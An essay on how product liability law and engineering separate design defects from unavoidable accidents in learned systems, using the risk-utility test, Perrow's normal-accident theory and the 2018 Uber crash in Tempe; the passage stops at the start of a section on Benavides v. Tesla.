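# Telling design defects from unavoidable accidents in learned systems

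## What counts as a defect, and what a learned system lacks

Product liability law lets people recover money from the maker or seller of a product that injured them. In most cases the injured person must show that a defect in the product caused the injury. Judges worked out what "defect" means in cases about soda bottles, power tools and cars, products whose makers could say in advance what each part should do.

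A learned system gets its behaviour mainly from training on data or rewards, rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Examples include driver-assistance software, chatbots and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. When one of these systems hurts someone, a court, regulator or safety evaluator has to decide whether the harm reveals a design flaw or is something no reasonable design would have prevented. To decide, they need a comparator, which is whatever they measure the system's behaviour against. The comparator for a truck axle can be an engineering drawing, but a chatbot has no equivalent.

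### Three kinds of product defect

*The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) traces the American rules to dissatisfaction with negligence, the older basis of liability, which required an injured person to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. The evidence was usually in the manufacturer's own files. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of California argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even if they had not been careless, because they are best placed to reduce the danger. His court adopted this rule, known as strict liability, in 1963. Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose "Restatements" of the law carry great weight with courts, endorsed it in § 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Almost every state then adopted it.

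Section 402A had one rule for all defects, but the Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) has three. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, reprints them. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit depart from its intended design, and the maker is liable for it however careful it was. A design defect is a flaw in the design, so every unit built to it shares the flaw. A product can also be defective because its maker left out reasonable instructions or warnings.

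A Texas case in the same chapter shows how the type of defect determines what a plaintiff must prove. In 1999 Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a nearly new Ford pickup and hit two parked cars. The rear axle assembly had come apart, which Ledesma said caused the crash and Ford said resulted from it. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's "specifications or planned output". Without that element, the court reasoned, jurors might find fault with a design without the proof of a safer alternative that Texas requires in design cases. The court also would not let jurors infer a defect from the breakdown alone, an inference that other states sometimes permit under the malfunction doctrine.

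Injured people have good reason to prefer the manufacturing category. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), liability for design and warning defects has drifted back toward negligence since the mid-twentieth century, and only liability for manufacturing defects has stayed truly strict.

### Two tests for a defective design

When a design is flawed, every unit has the flaw, so jurors cannot identify it by comparing one unit with others from the same production line, as they could if only that unit were flawed. American courts have therefore developed two tests for design defects.

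Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, accept this reasoning for products that plainly fail to do their job, such as a car whose steering fails as it leaves the dealership. They reject it for products that perform exactly as intended and still hurt someone, where they think the outcome would depend on the "jury's whim". Both men have a stake in the matter because they drafted the 1998 Restatement as its reporters. Clune replies that modern courts give jurors much more than intuition to rely on. In a Nevada case over a car that rolled over, Ford argued that no consumer has expectations about the strength-to-weight ratio of a roof. The court disagreed, reasoning that experts could explain the risks and the jury could then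 decide whether the roof protected people less than a reasonable consumer would expect.

The test works less well for AI than for car roofs. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, examines Australian law, which uses a version of the test under which goods are defective if they are less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". People may have no expectations about how an opaque diagnostic system should behave, or marketing may have inflated their expectations. And if the public does learn where a system tends to fail, a court may decide that users accepted a known danger, even if the maker could have removed it cheaply. This last problem looks the most serious for learned systems, because researchers often find and publish patterns in their failures.

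Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a feasible change would have prevented more expected harm than it cost in money and lost usefulness. The 1998 Restatement, in § 2(b), ties the test to a reasonable alternative design: a safer design that was practical when the product was sold and whose omission leaves the product "not reasonably safe". Twerski and Henderson say that they meant to capture in plain words a formula for negligence that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is negligent when

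B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI by counting as B the cost of content filters, guardrails, human oversight, or a ban on an agent's creating certain sub-agents. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, adds that an injured person could point to a developer's choices in cleaning the training data, setting the parameters of the training run and testing the model. An alternative design for a learned system can therefore be a different dataset or one more filter, and need not be a corrected line of code.

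The comparison is limited to products in the same category. Twerski and Henderson give the example of alcoholic drinks, which would be safer without the alcohol but also pointless. American courts have never held that a whole category of product is defective because its total risks exceed its total benefits, and they leave that judgement to legislatures. For new technology, the boundary of the category is open to dispute. The alternative to a driverless car might be a better driverless car or a car with a driver.

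States differ in how they use the two tests. In Clune's survey of the fifty states and the District of Columbia, seven states keep the classic consumer expectations test, while sixteen jurisdictions use risk-utility and require the injured person to show a reasonable alternative design. Five states let the injured person win under either test. Another five instruct juries on consumer expectations but require proof of an alternative design. California, Arizona, Colorado and Florida choose the test by the complexity of the case, and require risk-utility when jurors would need expert testimony to reach a conclusion, which would presumably include most disputes about trained models. The remaining states use other variants.

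In practice the division is narrower. Twerski and Henderson reviewed decisions up to early 2009 and found that plaintiffs rarely if ever reached a jury in an ordinary design case without evidence of a feasible alternative. Clune, who wants to keep the expectations test, repeats a later finding by Twerski that plaintiffs offer such evidence almost every time, even in the seven states that do not require it. The division is also narrow in Illinois, where the jury receives only a risk-utility instruction once either side introduces an alternative design.

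### A worked example

Suppose people use a system ten million times, and each use carries a one-in-a-million chance of an injury that costs $5 million. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The expected harm is ten injuries, or $50 million. The maker could have adopted change A, which costs $20 million and prevents six of the ten injuries, or change B, which costs $45 million and prevents seven.

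| Change the maker left out | Total cost | Injuries prevented | Harm avoided | Is the omission a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | 6 | $30 million | Yes |
| B, instead of A | $45 million | 7 | $35 million | No |
| A, if it also makes each use worth $1.50 less | $35 million | 6 | $30 million | No |

Under the risk-utility test, leaving out A is a defect because A would have prevented $30 million of harm for $20 million. Leaving out B is not a defect, because B would have cost another $25 million and prevented only $5 million more harm. The four injuries that remain after A are therefore tolerated under the test, but they are not physically unavoidable, since B would have prevented one of them.

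The bottom row adds lost usefulness. If A makes the system slower, or makes it refuse some harmless requests, users lose something on every use. A loss of $1.50 per use over ten million uses comes to $15 million, which raises the total cost of A to $35 million, and omitting it is no longer a defect. The verdict changes at a loss of one dollar per use. Few people could say whether an over-cautious answer from a chatbot costs its user fifty cents or two dollars, so a formula that looks exact can rest on a figure that nobody has measured. The verdict is just as sensitive to the estimate of injuries prevented. If A had prevented three injuries instead of six, it would have saved $15 million and cost $20 million, before counting any lost usefulness.

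Even if the design is found defective, each injured person must also show that the missing precaution would have avoided or reduced their own injury. If the maker sold the system without A, only six of the ten can show this. Engineers can often tell which six when the system is a truck, but with a trained model they may have to run the system again with the change and see whether it behaves differently.

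### Harm that the law already treats as unavoidable

Comment k to § 402A, which the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site (2002) reproduces in full, makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe products", which cannot be made safe in "the present state of human knowledge". Its main example is the Pasteur vaccine against rabies. The vaccine often caused serious injury, but the disease led to a dreadful death, so selling the vaccine was justified. Such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly and gives proper directions and warnings. Courts do not automatically grant this exemption to every drug. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1988), an Ohio vaccine case, Justice Douglas agreed with the majority that judges must decide case by case whether a product is unavoidably unsafe, but disagreed about the vaccine at issue.

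Twerski and Henderson report that most American courts do not hold a seller responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale. Lawyers often call this the state-of-the-art defence, and European law has its own version. A small minority of courts instead judge the seller by what is known by the time of trial. Which rule a court applies can decide a case about AI, because a safeguard that was unheard of at release may be routine two years later.

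What "unavoidable" means depends on what is held fixed. The Supreme Court of the United States divided over this in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz began to have seizures within a day of a routine childhood vaccination in 1992, and her parents sued over the vaccine's design. A federal statute bars suits over "unavoidable" vaccine side effects if the vaccine was properly prepared and carried proper warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, treated the design as fixed. He reasoned that a maker could always avoid a side effect by selling a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so "unavoidable" would mean nothing if the design could change. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, considered a side effect unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design would eliminate it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. Scalia objected that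 nobody could say how much extra cost counts as compromising. He also contrasted manufacturing defects, which can be identified as departures from a vaccine's licence, with alternative designs, which are "limited only by an expert's imagination".

The decision interprets one statute and applies only to vaccines, but the same disagreement arises over learned systems. If we treat the trained model as fixed, nearly every one of its errors was unavoidable, because the same model given the same input and settings would tend to err again. Far fewer were unavoidable if we also consider different training data, an added filter or a human supervisor. Charles Perrow's "normal accident", which arises from unforeseen interactions among the parts of a complex and tightly coupled system, is likewise unavoidable only if society keeps building such systems.

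### What engineers mean by a fault

Engineers define a defect in a way that resembles the lawyers' manufacturing defect. Their definition starts from a specification, which states what a system must do in each situation, completely enough to test against. Suppose a programmer types the wrong threshold into a program that computes income tax, which is the fault. The program then holds a wrong figure for taxable income, which is an error in its internal state. The taxpayer receives a wrong bill, which is the failure. The terms "fault", "error" and "failure" all presuppose a right answer, which tax law supplies in this case. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) similarly defines a software bug as a problem that makes what the developers built differ from the defined requirements.

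*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which also uses a tax program as its example, explains why this matters for blame. If every component has a specification, engineers can check each component separately and find the one that violates its specification. Most specifications are informal, and many are never written down, but being able to write one when needed is enough to settle who was at fault.

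To train a system, developers choose a model with a very large number of adjustable values, a collection of examples or a source of rewards, and a score that measures how badly the model is doing. An algorithm then changes the values a little at a time to improve the score. The developers specify the score, the data and the procedure, but not what the finished model must do in situations that were not in the data. A model with a good average score can still make many individual mistakes.

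Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. Developers turned to examples because people cannot fully define the category by rules. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronics, nonetheless assumes that engineers have completely specified each component's safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. The model is "correct by construction" with respect to its examples, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, but the examples do not cover every situation on the road. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) adds that developers also lack preconditions, statements of which inputs the model has to handle, so nobody can measure its correctness precisely.

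Someone can still look at a photograph and see that the model missed a pedestrian, but a wrong output doesn't show that the component is faulty. If a maker releases a recogniser knowing that it is right 99 times in 100, the one wrong answer doesn't violate anything the maker specified.

The gap does not affect every part of a product that contains a learned model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) classifies bugs in software agents built on language models, and several types occur in the ordinary code around the model: configuration errors, missing pieces of a prompt, and a parser that cannot read the model's output format. Engineers can diagnose these as they would bugs in conventional software. Even the paper's examples of bugs in the model itself are mismatches between the model and the task, such as asking a chat model to generate an image.

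For the trained part, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) redefines a fault as any human action in the design process, including a choice, that could affect the system's safety. One example is starting all of a network's adjustable values at zero, a known mistake that can prevent its units from learning different things. This definition brings engineering close to the law of design defects, where the complaint is also about a choice. But it makes the link to harm no easier to prove. The white paper reports that tracing a fault in training through to its effect on safety was intractable in practice because training is opaque and complex.

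### A flawed unit or a flawed design?

Software copies are identical, so manufacturing defects in the usual sense should be rare. Nguyen's example of one is an interrupted download that leaves one customer with a damaged copy. On this account, most defects in AI systems are design defects, because they come from the training data, the model's structure and its decision rules, which every copy shares.

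That sorting depends on what the "intended design" was. If it was the trained model exactly as it emerged, every intact copy conforms, and no wrong answer can be a manufacturing defect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, works through the other reading, in which the intended design was the goal the developers had in mind. Developers typically express safety aims as things to prevent, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so on this reading every crash departs from the maker's evident intent and counts as a malfunction, however careful the design and however unavoidable the failure. Geistfeld calls this result a "perfection tax" because it penalises the measures that developers add to reduce harm.

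Geistfeld's view may carry some weight with courts, since he is among those leading the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, which the Institute's council approved in October 2024. Others would accept the outcome he warns against. *Law Proofing the Future* regards truly strict liability, on the model of manufacturing defects, as a viable path for AI because injured people may be unable to identify any fault. The two positions differ over who should pay for the accidents that remain. Geistfeld worries about what makers will do if they must pay for all of them, especially where a maker could avoid liability by promising less. For example, if a company never claimed to filter harmful content, its system could not depart from an intent to do so.

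Training also blurs the line between manufacturing and design defects, because two runs of the same recipe can produce models that behave differently. Chance affects the starting values and the order of the examples. If the recipe is the design, an unlucky run looks like a manufacturing defect, but if the released model is the design, it is a design defect in millions of copies. The Restatement's drafters had no reason to choose between these descriptions, and the choice determines whether the injured person must produce an alternative design.

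### Five comparators

Without a specification, people who judge learned systems need something else to compare them against. One option is the maker's intent, which is the standard used for manufacturing defects. It works when the maker wrote the intention down in enough detail to check, as a car company does for a bolt. Geistfeld's argument shows what happens when the intention is only a goal. Another option is users' expectations, which an injured person has the advantage of being able to argue about without access to the maker's files.

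The risk-utility test compares a product with a feasible alternative design. This comparison has a particular difficulty for a trained model, because new training data can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the accident, so a version that avoids one injury may cause others. Whoever proposes the alternative has to count the injuries it may cause as well as those it avoids.

A competent human is the most intuitive comparison for machines that take over human work. Sharkey discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Abbott to judge such machines under negligence, with the computer in the place of the reasonable person. She objects that product liability can require more. Consumers may come to expect self-driving cars to be "inhumanly safe", and a design change that lowers the risk of each trip very slightly can bring a large benefit across a whole fleet. The human comparison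 is also difficult because a system may do better than people overall and still make mistakes that no attentive person would make.

The last comparator is a count of failures. Nguyen cites research that puts the accident risk of autonomous vehicles 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times higher in turns. A cluster like that can point to a design flaw before anyone has specified what the car should have done in a particular crash. Someone still has to decide how many failures are too many, and the count cannot show whether a particular person's injury came from one of the excess crashes.

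## Three Mile Island and the Tempe crash: are some accidents built in?

A manufacturer accused of selling a defective design may reply that such accidents are unavoidable with the technology. The best-known theory behind that reply is the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of normal accidents. Perrow meant it as a warning about certain industries, and it supports their manufacturers' defense less than its name suggests.

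### Four small failures

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overheated, and more than half of its core melted. Perrow expanded the argument of his position paper on the accident into a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, traces the meltdown to four failures, three of which had happened before. The fourth was the breakdown of a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. Following their training, the operators cut back the high-pressure injection of water into the reactor, which made matters worse. The designers had not considered that pockets of steam could cause misleading readings in the control room. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident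 understood what was happening; otherwise, the whole core might have melted.

Perrow attributed the accident to two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other along paths that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a problem in one can spread to the other even though they look unrelated. A tightly coupled system has little slack. The process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and only one method works, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow placed whole industries on a grid according to these two properties.

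| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Normal accidents belong to the top right cell, where parts interact in unexpected ways and failures spread quickly. A dam failure also spreads damage quickly, but engineers can understand what happened because a part gave way. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

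Alarms and backups are the usual remedy for unreliable parts, but Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that they add complexity and may therefore create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) describe how two contradictory pressure gauges at Three Mile Island left the operators more confused. They worry that software that explains an AI system's errors could have the same effect, since a plausible but wrong explanation can delay a diagnosis more than a bare fault message would.

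### What Perrow held fixed

Perrow argues that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident of this kind, but people can change both properties. Jet engines are more linear than the piston engines they replaced. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible. American power companies, Perrow writes, scaled up a small naval reactor to an unsafe size to save money. A meltdown may have been inevitable given that design, but the design itself was a choice. Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving and much less efficient.

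Perrow recommended sharply shrinking, completely redesigning or abandoning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) favours building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. He would close systems that cannot be built this way, and he thought existing nuclear plants were among them. In the United States, legislatures rather than courts would decide on such closures.

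The theory also covers fewer accidents than its fame suggests. In a pure normal accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong. Perrow thought ordinary component failures were far more common, and preventable. He excluded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because designers, managers and workers made major mistakes in all of them.

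Even Perrow had trouble telling unavoidable accidents from preventable ones. In a 2011 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he presented the Fukushima nuclear disaster as the kind of unpredictable cascade that his theory describes. By December 2012 he had changed his mind. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had just admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow now wrote that Fukushima was not a normal accident. His account of the physical meltdown hadn't changed, but he had learned what the company knew beforehand. That kind of evidence is usually in a company's files.

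### Four replies to Perrow

One group of researchers looked for organisations that should have had normal accidents but had not. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises their studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid. Staff in these "high-reliability organisations" examine near misses, and they treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They practise dealing with surprises, and anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations. Perrow had argued that tight coupling requires central control while complexity requires decisions on the spot, and that an organisation can hardly provide both. The researchers replied that it can provide both if training and culture are uniform and decisions are local.

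Perrow was unconvinced. He cites Scott Sagan's study of near misses in the American nuclear arsenal, which compared the two theories and found the reliability account inadequate. Williams and Yampolskiy report a compromise by Shrivastava and colleagues, who think both sides neglected time. An accident that is bound to happen eventually may still be unlikely while the system is in use, so "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". Meanwhile, a good safety record makes people complacent, and daily practice drifts away from written procedure until an emergency exposes the gap. Time also matters for liability, because a court weighing a precaution needs to know how much it would have lowered the rate of accidents, and it can't learn that from a claim that accidents are inevitable.

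The engineer Nancy Leveson agrees with Perrow that accidents can happen when every component works as specified, but she is more hopeful about preventing them. In her approach, called systems safety, engineers start from the losses they want to avoid and work back to hazards, the states of the system from which those losses can follow. They can then remove or control a hazard without predicting every sequence of events that leads to it. For example, a car travelling fast towards something it cannot identify is in a hazardous state, whatever caused the recognition failure.

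The sociologist John Downer offers a different explanation of why some accidents are unavoidable. In what he calls an "epistemic accident", a technology fails because engineers held a belief that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be false. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof in 1988. Engineers had believed that a crack in the aircraft's skin would open a small flap and let the air out safely, but many tiny cracks joined up instead. Such accidents need neither complexity nor tight coupling, and Downer expects them most often in highly innovative technology. They are also likely to recur until somebody corrects the belief, so engineers learn more from them than from a freak combination of faults. For a product maker, the argument resembles the state-of-the-art defence, and it too weakens once the maker has had evidence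 against the belief.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common accuracy score for classifiers), doubt that surprise explains much. They argue that the hazards behind the famous disasters were mostly known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching Challenger in the cold. About two and a half years before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, its own stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Kroll and colleagues see the same habits in AI companies, including constant rush, safety reviewers without a veto, and benchmark scores treated as a measure of safety.

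Their evidence has a weakness that Perrow had already described. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, and nobody checks the plants that had both and ran safely. Similarly, a large organisation produces many warnings, and people go back to read the ones that came true. The paper also keeps some of Perrow's theory, since it describes Chernobyl as the result of interactions among parts that worked as their designers had imagined. Its argument works best as a rule about evidence: investigators should check what people inside the organisation had been saying before accepting that nobody could have foreseen an accident.

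### Normal accidents in AI

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2018. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), he argued that even narrow AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex and opaque, interact quickly, serve designers with competing objectives, and are developed in a competitive race. Opacity and speed correspond closely to Perrow's complexity and coupling. Competing objectives and racing fit less well. They are pressures on companies, and a company could have reduced the harm that results from its hurry. Perrow agreed that such pressures multiply the small failures that can interact, but they are absent from his pure case.

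Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, argue that the danger lies in the links between systems. As AI spreads, they expect algorithms to interact directly and become tightly coupled, making a normal accident "only a matter of time". That prediction applies better to groups of interacting AI agents than to a single product. It also has no date, so no number of safe years could refute it. Neither work gives a court a way to tell whether a particular accident was inevitable, which requires examining that accident in detail.

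### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates such accidents without assigning fault, and the law bars its reports from civil damages suits. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore examines causes and leaves open whether the car was defective. Investigators used the car's data to reconstruct its approach at about 44 mph.

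| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Continued |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, several times each | Nowhere or along the next lane | Continued |
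| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator took the wheel |

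The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Each time her class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. An "unknown object" had no goal either, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was.

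### Design choices and unforeseen interactions

As Uber's software changed its classification of the woman with the bicycle, it labelled her a vehicle, though nobody at Uber had decided that it should. This part of the crash most resembles the unexplained error of a learned system, and the NTSB explains it least. In one sentence of its report, the NTSB attributes the misclassification to the absence of a crosswalk. In its later analysis, it treats classification and path prediction as separate problems, and says of classification only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The agency expected such errors in experimental software and criticised Uber for having too few safeguards against them.

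The software erased the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her. This is where the crash comes closest to one of Perrow's interactions, because the unstable classification and the erasure rule might each have done little harm alone. But the combination is hard to call unforeseeable. The rule applied only when a classification changed, so whoever wrote it knew that classifications would change, though they may not have expected so many changes in four seconds.

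Uber's software did not assign people outside crosswalks the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Leaving out that goal was a design choice, and Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them, operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on the road, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

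Uber deliberately designed its software to delay emergency braking. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or for a very sudden change in braking. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not tell the operator that the delay had begun. After that second, it braked hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking fully to reduce the impact.

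Uber's reason was fear of false alarms, which could make a car brake violently when it didn't need to. The fear had some basis. Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say that sudden braking caused any of these, but they are the kind of crash that unnecessary braking could cause.

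The pause may have mattered less than the limits on braking. Uber also capped how fast braking could build up, at 5 metres per second cubed, so the car would have needed more than a second to reach full braking. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that without the pause, but with the same limits, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. It also suggests that with the cap of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber later adopted, the speed would have been in the low twenties. Both figures leave out the extra fraction of a second she would have had to get clear. A lawsuit that attacked only the pause would have had trouble showing that she would have lived without it, so attacking the pause and the cap together would have made a much better case.

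The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Perrow's theory predicts this kind of trouble when engineers add a second safety system. But Uber's engineers had foreseen the interaction, and they avoided it by removing a safeguard.

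Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed of impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours the brake, but in a British closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on a priority rule and left the Volvo system on. An alternative design was therefore feasible, at least by December 2018.

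The operator supervising the car was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and failure to counter complacency, along with the pedestrian's conduct and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

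Uber had made that inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it knew of the problem. Research on automation had long found that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that they get worse as the machine gets better. Kroll and colleagues use the case to illustrate the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a human who absorbs the blame for a failure of the larger system. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. (Kroll and colleagues call the victim a bicyclist, which was also the software's last guess. She was on foot.)

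Tempe was not a normal accident by Perrow's criterion. He reserved the term for cases in which everyone tried very hard to be safe, and Uber had neither a safety division nor a formal safety plan. A car at 44 mph is tightly coupled, so one error left little time to correct the next. But nearly every factor that turned a misclassification into a death was a decision that someone had made and later reversed. Tempe supports Kroll and colleagues on this point, though one badly run test programme cannot show how often a careful company would have been surprised in the same way.

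Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, braked and avoided her. Uber ran the test itself and knew which scene the software had to handle, which weakens the evidence. The drawbacks of the changes are also uncertain. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A jury applying the risk-utility test would want to know whether false alarms increased at 45 mph.

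### Judging software by how safely it fails

If some errors are inevitable, a court could ask how the product handled the error instead of whether the maker should have prevented it. Choi (2019), in *Crashworthy Code*, takes this idea from car cases of the late 1960s, in which courts held carmakers liable for designs that injured people during a crash, even though the maker had not caused the crash and some crashes were statistically certain to happen. Choi would treat software errors, which he calls code crashes, the same way. Makers would have a duty to make errors less harmful, and courts would consider only whether the design included adequate fault tolerance, meaning techniques that keep a system reasonably safe after part of it fails.

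Choi gives up on prevention because software is so complex. Margot Kaminski's review for Jotwell quotes his warning that a thoroughly tested program could "still emerge with errors so basic a jury would be appalled". A basic error is therefore poor evidence that the maker was careless. Missing fault tolerance is better evidence, because the techniques are known and an expert can check the code for them.

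This proposal fits much of the Tempe crash. A court could ask why the car did not brake to soften a collision it could no longer avoid, and why Uber had switched off an independent braking system without fully replacing it. These are ordinary engineering questions, and the court would not have to find out why the software mistook a woman for a vehicle. The NTSB found against Uber on both.

The proposal works less well for the preceding four seconds. Fault tolerance usually needs a signal that something has gone wrong, but the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The classifications "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" were all valid outputs. The software registered no emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a backup that waited for one would have started too late to prevent the collision.

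Even so, the software gave a usable signal when it kept changing its classification of a single object in the road. Engineers could have made the car slow down whenever that happened, without having to determine which classification was correct. Such a rule would be a control on a hazard in Leveson's sense, and a court could reasonably ask why Uber had nothing like it. But the car would also slow for ambiguous shadows and plastic bags, which could be dangerous with traffic behind it.

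That trade-off exposes a gap in Choi's standard. Uber's one-second pause was a form of fault tolerance, since it protected the car against false alarms, but it also slowed the car's response to real ones. A court that asked only whether the design tolerated faults might have counted the pause in Uber's favor. To judge the pause, the court would have to compare the harm from braking unnecessarily with the harm from braking late, which is the risk-utility test again, applied to a smaller part of the product. Human checking has the same problem. Dietterich cites 15 police deployments of face recognition in South Wales that produced 2,451 false alarms and found 234 wanted people. He argues that officers could manage that ratio if they had time to check each alarm, but not while facing an armed suspect.

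Some failures give no warning signal. Kroll and colleagues mention a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient must not take, with a nurse in place to catch the mistake. The chatbot may give the same wrong answer, fluently, every time. Its output doesn't switch between categories, and there is no approaching collision to trigger a brake. A maker could add a separate program that checks each recommendation against a list of dangerous drug combinations, and Choi's test would work well where such a list exists. Where nobody can write the list, the injured person would first have to show that the error was detectable at a reasonable cost, and so would again have to prove a feasible alternative design.

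## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury judges a driver-assistance system

The NTSB did not decide whether Uber's car was defective, but in *Benavides v. Tesla* a federal jury in Miami had to decide whether a Tesla was defective when its driver had been reaching for his phone. On 1 August 2025 the jurors found Tesla partly responsible for one death and one serious injury, and liable for about $243 million. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a law firm's commentary from the defence side, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

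### The crash on Card Sound Road

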